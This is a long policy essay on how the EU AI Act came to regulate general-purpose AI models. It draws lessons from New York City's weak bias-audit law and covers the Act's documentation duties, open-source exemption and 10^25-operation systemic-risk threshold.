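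Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied nine days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called these risks hypothetical and the letter a distraction from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology. But they also wanted regulation and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions.

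The April brief nevertheless drew signatures from both camps. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks, signed it, as did six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI. So did Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute. Gebru and colleagues had not mentioned catastrophic risk in it, and a duty to examine a model before release makes sense for either reason. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, though it asked for many of the same things:

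| | Duties for developers | Outside checks | Risks they stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues | Scrutiny before release, without a list of requirements | Details left open | Bias, hate speech, loss of privacy |
| Muller (ALLAI) | High-risk requirements if a high-risk use is foreseeable | Not discussed | Errors repeated across many products, manipulation, some loss of control |
| AlgorithmWatch | Assessments of effects on rights and the environment | Independent audits of those assessments | Discrimination, treatment of workers, environmental damage |
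| Brakel and Uuk | The Parliament's requirements, plus checks on customers | Certification before release | Weapons, unpredictable abilities, disinformation, discrimination |

AlgorithmWatch paid the most attention to the people affected. It proposed rights that the April brief did not include: a rejected job applicant could demand an explanation, speak to a human and enforce both rights against any company in the chain, including the developer.

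The reasons for regulating also affect how wide the law should be. An old face recognition model can lead the police to the wrong person, so people concerned with present harms need a wide category. People concerned with weapons or loss of control may only need the law to cover a few of the most capable models. In *RCG Position Paper*, written for an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, Bas (2023) made six recommendations to the negotiators that October. Four were about regulating frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

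The two groups also need different tests. One wants to know whether a model treats people differently by religion or sex, and the other whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. The people to consult also differ, since job applicants may know a lot about unfair hiring software but can't judge whether a set of chemical instructions would work.

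Many positions mixed both kinds of concern. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 brief relied mostly on present harms, including a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide. By July 2023, Brakel and Uuk also warned that AI could help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Muller listed bias and job losses but also worried about autonomy. She thought that BabyAGI, a program that splits a goal into tasks and gives them to several instances of GPT-4, showed "a form of autonomous replication". That was an exaggeration, because the program handed out tasks and did not copy the model to other computers.

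In a July policy brief, Maham and Küspert (2023) grouped nine risks under unreliability, misuse and systemic risk. In December, Stanford CRFM (2023) listed the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the groups that wanted requirements for foundation models. Several groups favoured tiered requirements, which made agreement easier. Lawmakers could give all developers some basic duties and require only those with the most capable models to test for the most dangerous abilities.

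## How required checks became formalities under other laws

Three months after Gebru and colleagues warned about checkbox exercises, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain software that assesses job applicants and to publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software before.

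Many of these audits revealed little about whether the software was fair. Employers could decide that the law did not cover them, and nobody had to act on a bad result. Auditors measured fairness by a single ratio and worked for paying clients.

### What the audits measure

The auditor calculates how often the software selects applicants from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

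US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't decide court cases. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no "specific actions" after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

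The ratio is also a narrow measure of fairness. The required calculations leave out age and disability, and they don't show whether the software can recognise a good applicant. Software that picked people at random would get a ratio close to 1, given enough applicants.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

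The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers it only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

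When an audit is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Their sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell students, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits after searching for hundreds of hours. By November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

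Self-reporting leaves similar gaps in government. New York State asked its agencies to list the AI they use, and 13 agencies reported 19 programs. The list omitted several high-profile programs, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what the software does, so that any tool that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit. The AI Act comes closer to this because it lists recruitment as a sensitive use. However, the Council's 2022 draft would have exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, a loophole similar to the one New York gives employers.

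Some employers may have had an audit done but not published it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. The researchers calculate that the fine for breaking the city's law is at most $547,500 a year. A federal discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

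Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were hiding bad results. In the later and larger collection, however, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are hard to compare because an audit contains many ratios, but the second shows that many employers did publish unfavourable results. Concealment probably explains some of the missing audits, but nobody knows how many.

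### How biased software can pass

An auditor may combine data from several jobs, and even from several employers that use the same software. The city's guidance does not require the jobs to be of the same type. Suppose an employer uses one product to screen applicants for warehouse manager (job A) and receptionist (job B):

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 for women |
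| Job B | 10 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.36 for men |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 58 of 200 | 0.97 for women |

The software favours men for manager jobs and women for front-desk jobs, and its impact ratio is well below 0.8 for each. When the auditor combines the two jobs, the biases almost cancel out, and the published ratio is 0.97. Every number in the calculation is correct, but the software's preference for women at the front desk doesn't help a woman it rejected as a manager.

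How often this happens is unknown, because Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. They also often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. An employer using the software for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data.

Missing information about applicants can hide bias too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave those people out of the ratios. In the earlier example, the software selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, and all of them were women the software rejected, counting them would lower the rate for women to 40 out of 150 and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If the software had selected all 50, women would have the higher rate (90 out of 150), and the ratio for men would be 0.83.

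Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing people. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that the worst case is unlikely, because it puts all the missing people in one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the others in sex and race, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for anyone to treat a published pass as reliable.

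The weakest audits used no real applicants. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use "test data", and the city deliberately set no requirements for it so that good practice could develop. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores land above the median about equally often for every group, so the required calculation gives a ratio near 1, with almost no chance of a bad result, however the software treats real people.

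### Auditors and inspectors

The city bars auditors who work for the employer or the software's vendor, helped develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in either company. It does not approve or assign auditors, so the company that needs the audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for harsh reports may struggle to get more work.

There are signs that required checks became formalities, but no proof. One auditor declared in its reports that software had "passed" standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed anything. Clients whose software failed might not have published their reports, so the auditor could still have been honest.

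The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but it lets auditors contract out parts of the work, such as examining an algorithm. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) cites research on conventional audits in which lead auditors struggle to supervise such contractors even on familiar work.

New York City's regulator rarely read audit reports closely, which could have made up for weak auditors. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department enforcing the law relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, three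 quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so the review could not catch a company that had not published one.

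The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

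Enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and it lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

Job seekers were supposed to provide another check by avoiding employers with biased software. But even the trained students often failed to find the documents in half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant. An applicant who understood a ratio of 0.7 would still not know whether the human recruiters were any fairer.

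The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. The researchers thought the law was most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what the software does and whether they need it. Whether applicants are better off depends on who or what now reads their CVs.

### Impact assessments and paperwork

Under EU data protection law, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation decides whether the risk is high, writes the assessment itself and usually does not have to publish it.

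UK police forces have a similar duty. South Wales Police wrote an assessment for a face recognition system that may have scanned 500,000 faces between 2017 and 2019. A lower court accepted the assessment in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled it inadequate in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), partly because the police had assumed that the system did not infringe the right to privacy.

The court also found that the police had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to give details of its training data, the kind of obstacle the April brief said downstream users would face. This is a single case that came to court only because a member of the public sued, so it can't show how common such assessments are.

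Model cards are short documents that developers publish with an AI model to describe it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A company deciding whether to build on a model needs to know its limitations and test results. These cards were largely voluntary. A legal duty would probably lead developers to fill in more of the empty sections, but they could do so with standard phrases.

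Many small firms can't afford a lawyer, so they already use free online checkers, where they enter details about a product and get a report on which AI Act rules apply. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They also ran six test cases, including CV-screening software, through the eight tools that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

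Ten of the 12 tools cover whether a system is banned or high-risk, but only four or five cover each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. The gap is smaller for general-purpose AI models. Nine tools help a company work out whether its model might pose systemic risk, and six cover the extra duties if it does.

A tool can often classify a product by asking a few questions, but to check the quality of the product's training data it needs evidence about the data, which most of the tools never request. Tao and colleagues saw no tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before it gave a legal conclusion. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a user with a weaker case could also object.

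Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools may give firms a "false sense of compliance". They studied the tools and their reports, not the firms that use them, so the risk is plausible but nobody has yet measured it. Some tools are meant only to classify a product, and they do that. But a small firm may think it has finished once it has the report, which only identifies the work it has to do.

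### The case for fixed tests

So far the evidence seems to support Gebru and colleagues, but much of what went wrong in New York came from rules that left too much to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let them exclude some past data if they disclose the choice. An auditor with this much freedom can try several time periods or combinations of jobs and report the one that looks best. Stricter rules would have prohibited the random scores and the mixing of managers with receptionists.

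Fixed tests also make mistakes visible. An impact ratio in New York cannot be higher than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Gerchick and colleagues could spot this only because the law prescribes a formula. They would have had nothing to compare if each auditor had written a free-form essay on fairness.

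*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores the developers of large models out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Because every company faced the same questions, none could choose only those that made it look good. But the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies since 2024, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. Keeping the questions fixed makes scores easier to compare over time, but the questions go out of date. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could also score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

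Wright and colleagues want the law to set a minimum ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". A minimum would give the regulator something to enforce. But it would not have caught the software in the example, which passes easily at 0.97 once the auditor combines the two jobs. It would also give employers another reason to claim that the law does not cover them. For a minimum to work, the law would also have to say which software it covers and require separate results for each job.

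Even separate results for each job would miss age discrimination, so New York's experience supports a fixed test only as a minimum, alongside a duty to look for other problems.

The best evidence on what makes outside checks work comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then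 reduced their pollution.

Both groups of factories faced the same legal limit, so a fixed standard was not enough to keep the auditors honest. The researchers changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributed. But New York had none of these measures. Employers there chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone repeated the auditors' work.

Gerchick and colleagues suggest a cheap improvement in which employers would send every audit to the regulator in a standard format for a public archive. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. An archive would preserve earlier results and make annual audits easier to track. It would still contain only the audits that employers chose to submit, unless the regulator also knew which employers used the software.

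A software audit is harder to repeat than a factory audit, where a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney. Someone auditing hiring software needs access to the product and the applicants' data, and New York's auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed even when the employer was their client.

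## How the exemption was rejected and the rules were written, June 2023 to August 2024

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that gave every developer of a foundation model duties of its own. Under this text, the large company in the CV-screening example could no longer avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its instructions. Before selling the model, it would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, reduce them, and explain any that remained. It would also have to vet its training data, test the model and tell customers how to use it.

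According to Gstrein and colleagues, Kai Zenner, who worked on the law for a member of the Parliament, described this as a view of the whole value chain. The aim was to catch problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final product.

Developers of models that generate text, images or video had further duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote, gives ChatGPT as an example of such a model. These developers would have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The full amendments, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, also required developers to keep their technical documentation for ten years.

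The Parliament required developers to take account of the latest measurement methods but did not name a test. A new AI Office would bring together benchmarking bodies and issue non-binding guidance. In a recital about high-risk systems, members added that declared performance figures "cannot be considered proof of future levels". They seem to have shared some of the worry Gebru and colleagues had expressed two months earlier.

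### Stanford's test of ten developers

The day after the vote, four researchers at Stanford published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), a first estimate of how far developers were from complying. They counted 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's text, dropped the ten they could not judge from public information, and scored ten developers on the other 12. Three of these concerned training data, two computing resources and energy, four the model itself, and three its deployment.

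Each requirement was worth 0 to 4 points, so a perfect score was 48. The two lead researchers scored everything separately, then discussed their disagreements with the other two to settle them. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

No developer came close to 48 points. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the research project BigScience, got 36. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each got fewer than ten, according to Techzine's *Research*. Aleph Alpha was German, so the duties would have applied to a European company as well as American ones.

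Most developers scored 0 or 1 on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Many listed the risks of their models, but few described what they had done about them or how well it had worked. None explained why it had left some risks unaddressed, although the Parliament's text expressly required this explanation. Developers also rarely tested their models for malicious use or for performance on unusual input.

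Open and closed models lost points in different areas. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models, got 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources. Google got 11 of 12 for deployment, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can see and control what customers do with it.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement would have scored 42. No developer had done so, and the two companies earned some of their points in conflicting ways, OpenAI by keeping control of its model and Hugging Face by being open. The researchers acknowledged that publishing a model makes some deployment duties harder to meet. Their conclusion is more convincing for documentation, where they saw no serious obstacle for any developer.

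The scores also didn't measure compliance exactly. Under the Parliament's text, much of the documentation would have gone to authorities and customers, so a company with excellent private records could still score badly. However, the ten omitted requirements included some of the most demanding, so leaving them out could have made the scores too high. The researchers thought their scores understated how hard full compliance would be.

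They also had a stake in the outcome. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes how the centre engaged extensively with EU legislators in the following months. Among other things, it wanted a more precise law. The draft would have required a description of the model's performance, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted that to include at least accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. Reporting only average accuracy would then not have been enough. New York's experience supports this kind of minimum list, although the list would not have specified how to measure fairness.

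### The executives' letter

At the end of June, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus published an open letter warning that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They objected mainly to its heavy regulation of foundation models regardless of use, which they expected to drive innovative companies abroad and investors away. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts, which could adapt them as the technology changed.

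Many of these companies mainly used other people's models, so they stood to gain from better documentation. They may have feared that developers would pass on the costs, or that there would soon be no European developer to buy from. The letter contained no estimate of either effect. The Stanford scores suggest that much of the early work would have been documentation, which is cheap compared with training a large model. Testing and risk reduction could have cost much more, but nobody had measured those costs.

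The proposal for an expert body was better than the prediction of an exodus. It was based on the view that a statute is a poor place for technical detail, which Gebru and colleagues had also argued. But it did not specify who the experts would be or whether a company could be punished for ignoring them.

### Self-regulation and the December deal

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated through the autumn of 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council, sought a compromise that imposed more duties for the most capable models than for the rest. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises Spain's proposal of 7 November. The Commission alone would enforce certain duties on foundation models, and it could demand access to a model during an investigation. "High-impact" models would also have to undergo adversarial evaluations, or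 red teaming.

Later that month France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Every developer would have to publish a model card with information such as what the model could do, its limits, and the results of bias and security studies. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check that developers used the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers broke the code.

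The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the danger lay in how people used the technology, not in the technology itself. Google and OpenAI had made the same argument in 2022, and the replies had not changed. For example, a developer that trains its model on private phone numbers has created a problem before anyone applies the model.

The governments also objected to writing untested norms into law. Like Gebru and colleagues, they started from the premise that nobody had a settled method for evaluating these models. The researchers concluded that developers should face broad scrutiny that no single test should satisfy, while the governments wanted developers to report what they already did until better norms existed. But in the meantime, a company with no duty to look for risks would have less reason to develop ways of finding them.

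Industrial policy mattered too. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which both hoped to compete with much larger American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, was a prominent opponent of the Parliament's rules. A young company has more to lose from paperwork than Google, which is a reason to lighten the duties of small developers, but the paper would have lightened Google's as well.

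The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models without binding duties. A later study of model cards on Hugging Face gave their objection some support, finding that developers tended to neglect the sections on limitations and evaluation. A duty to publish a card, without penalties or required tests, might have done little to change that.

Negotiators settled the matter on 8 December 2023, during what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. All providers of general-purpose AI models would have to document their models, and providers whose models posed systemic risk would also have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May.

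| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All developers of foundation models | Left to codes of conduct | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Information about the model | Documentation for authorities and customers | Model card | Documentation for authorities and customers, with an open-source exemption |
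| Outside testers | Independent experts, as one suitable method | Not required | Not required, though a recital mentions them |
| Penalties | From the start | None at first | Fines |

For most models, the final Act is closer to the three governments' paper than the paper's critics might have wished. A developer whose model does not pose systemic risk mainly has to disclose information about it. But the disclosure is a legal duty and the law lists its contents, so the developer cannot decide alone what makes a good model card.

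### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The final text dropped the term "foundation model" and put the new duties in a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines these models by their generality and their competence at many tasks. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers both models sold through online access and models offered as free downloads. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

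The definition does not mention intended purpose. If the large company's terms forbid using its model for recruitment, the model is still a general-purpose AI model and the company keeps its duties. This removed the exemption in the Council's 2022 text.

A recital in the adopted text from the Council of the EU gives one rough measure of generality. A model with at least a billion parameters counts as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, without human labels. The later indicator in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 10²³ operations, is much stricter for small models. By the usual estimate, explained below, a model with a billion parameters would reach it only after training on almost 17 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A small model can therefore count as general under the recital but fall short of the Commission's indicator.

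A company that builds a chatbot on its own model has the duties for both. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model into a new one is responsible only for the change. For instance, it may add information about its own training data to the existing documentation. This protects a small firm from having to explain choices a large company made years earlier.

### What every provider has to do

Article 53 contains four main duties, which the European Commission's edition sets out in the version of July 2026:

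- The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

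The small firm with the CV-screening software gains a right to information regardless of the large company's terms on recruitment, but how much it will learn is less clear. In the Council of the EU's text, the annexes to the Act contain one list of information for authorities and a shorter one for customers. Authorities should receive details of the provider's methods for detecting bias in its data, where applicable. The customers' list includes the type and origin of the data and how the provider prepared it, but does not mention those methods or test results.

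Suppose the large company knows that its model scores Muslim applicants lower. The customers' list does not specifically require it to tell the small firm. But the list is a minimum, and Article 53 separately requires the company to give customers information that provides "a good understanding" of the model's limitations. Scoring one religious group lower is surely a limitation for anyone who might use the model to rank people. The company could still try to withhold some details as trade secrets, which the article also protects.

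If the large company has never tested for this bias, it may have nothing to disclose. Article 53 requires the company to document its testing process and evaluation results, which implies some testing. But the article does not specify how much to test or what to test for, and it does not require the company to fix what it finds. The Parliament's text would have required providers to look for foreseeable risks in every foundation model. For models without systemic risk, the final Act moved most of that work back to the companies that build high-risk products.

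The Parliament had also wanted to make unfair terms in contracts for AI components non-binding on small firms when a larger supplier imposed them. Under the final Act, the AI Office can only recommend model terms, which companies may ignore.

EU law lets companies copy publicly available works to analyse them unless the owner has reserved that right, as a newspaper can do by putting a machine-readable notice on its website. The copyright duty requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting such notices. In the recitals, lawmakers extended this duty to any provider that sells in the EU, even if it trained the model in a country with looser rules.

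The final rules require a broader summary of training data than the Parliament proposed. The Parliament wanted a summary of the copyrighted material used to train generative AI, so developers would first have had to work out what was under copyright. The final duty covers all training content and applies to all general-purpose AI models. The summary doesn't have to be very detailed, since the recitals in the Council of the EU's text say a provider can list its main data collections and describe the rest in a narrative.

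Checkbox compliance is a real danger here. Under the same recitals, the AI Office is supposed to monitor whether providers have met the two duties, but not to check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A company could publish a decent policy, follow it badly and still satisfy the office. The summary has some use even if no official examines the data behind it, because an author whose book appears in a named collection can at least sue under ordinary copyright law. The summary is less useful to someone whose work came from a website the provider described only in general terms.

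Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation for ten years. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives one outsider a reason to read the documents, though the provider chooses and presumably pays that person.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models got a partial exemption. They do not have to write the documentation for authorities or customers, and do not need a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information about its use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, as lawmakers explained in the recitals, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it.

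This resolves much of the concern about volunteers and universities, which nobody had answered well in 2022. It also partly fits the Stanford results, in which open developers had disclosed more about their data and computing resources than closed ones. But whether a model qualifies depends more on its licence than on how much its developer discloses. The first LLaMA, which Bommasani and colleagues treated as a broadly open release, was licensed for non-commercial research only, so it would probably not have qualified.

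Developers can also lose the exemption by making money from a model. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text exclude developers that charge for the model, sell technical support for it, or require users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Putting a model on a public repository does not by itself count as making money. A company that gives its model away but earns its income from support contracts therefore needs the documentation, even though a research group could publish a similar model without it.

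With an open model, the small firm can run thousands of paired CVs without asking permission and retrain the model if the results are bad. Nobody can change the model without the firm's knowledge. But the firm has no right to the customer documentation, and reading billions of parameters will not show it why the model rates some names above others.

The exemption ends altogether if the model poses systemic risk, mainly because a company can switch off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The recitals stress early notice to the AI Office for the same reason.

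### How the threshold works

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

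Researchers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

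| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Example A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Example B | 112 billion | 15 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Example C | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

GPT-3, whose bias against Muslims was one of the first arguments for regulating developers, would have needed about 30 times as much training computation to reach the threshold. Mistral's first public model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed to train on nearly 240 trillion tokens to reach it.

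The formula covers only the main training run. Under a recital in the Council of the EU's text, computation for synthetic training data and for fine-tuning before release also counts. If the developer of Example A uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on these, the total becomes 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model exceeds the threshold. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs only about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, so size alone is a poor guide to training computation.

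### What the threshold misses

Training computation is a narrow measure of danger. Examples A and B are practically the same model, but only B is automatically presumed to pose systemic risk. Training computation also doesn't measure what a model learned. Two developers could each use 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, one after removing detailed virology papers from the training data and the other after adding more. Only testing the finished models would show which was better at helping someone make a pathogen.

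As a trigger, though, computation has advantages over a capability test. A developer plans its training run months ahead, so it can tell whether it will cross the threshold before the model exists. Under Article 52 it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. It also can't change how much computation the training used by coaching the model, as it might train a model to do well on a benchmark. The threshold is arbitrary, but this does less harm than if the number replaced an evaluation, because a developer that crosses it must then evaluate the model properly.

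The number does most harm below the line, where nobody has to investigate. The Commission knew this. In a Q&A, the European Commission accepted that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risk through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The Act therefore allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

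- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation, cost or energy used for training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

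Reach may matter most to people concerned with present harms. An ordinary model that scores CVs for 10,000 European companies could affect far more job applicants than a more capable one that few companies use. But having 10,000 business users does not automatically make a model systemic. The Commission must first learn that the model deserves attention, then weigh the criteria together and decide.

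A provider must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the provider would have to decide for itself that the model matched the most advanced ones, and it has little reason to do so. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the extra duties apply.

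Lawmakers set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, according to the European Commission. The Commission put the cost of training one in the tens of millions and wrote that a handful of companies made such models. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford that much computation, and the threshold may cover models that are no longer remarkable. Better training methods also let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so models that would once have crossed the threshold may fall below it.

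If methods become three times more efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match Example C with a ninth of the computation, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the threshold. The new model would have the same capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

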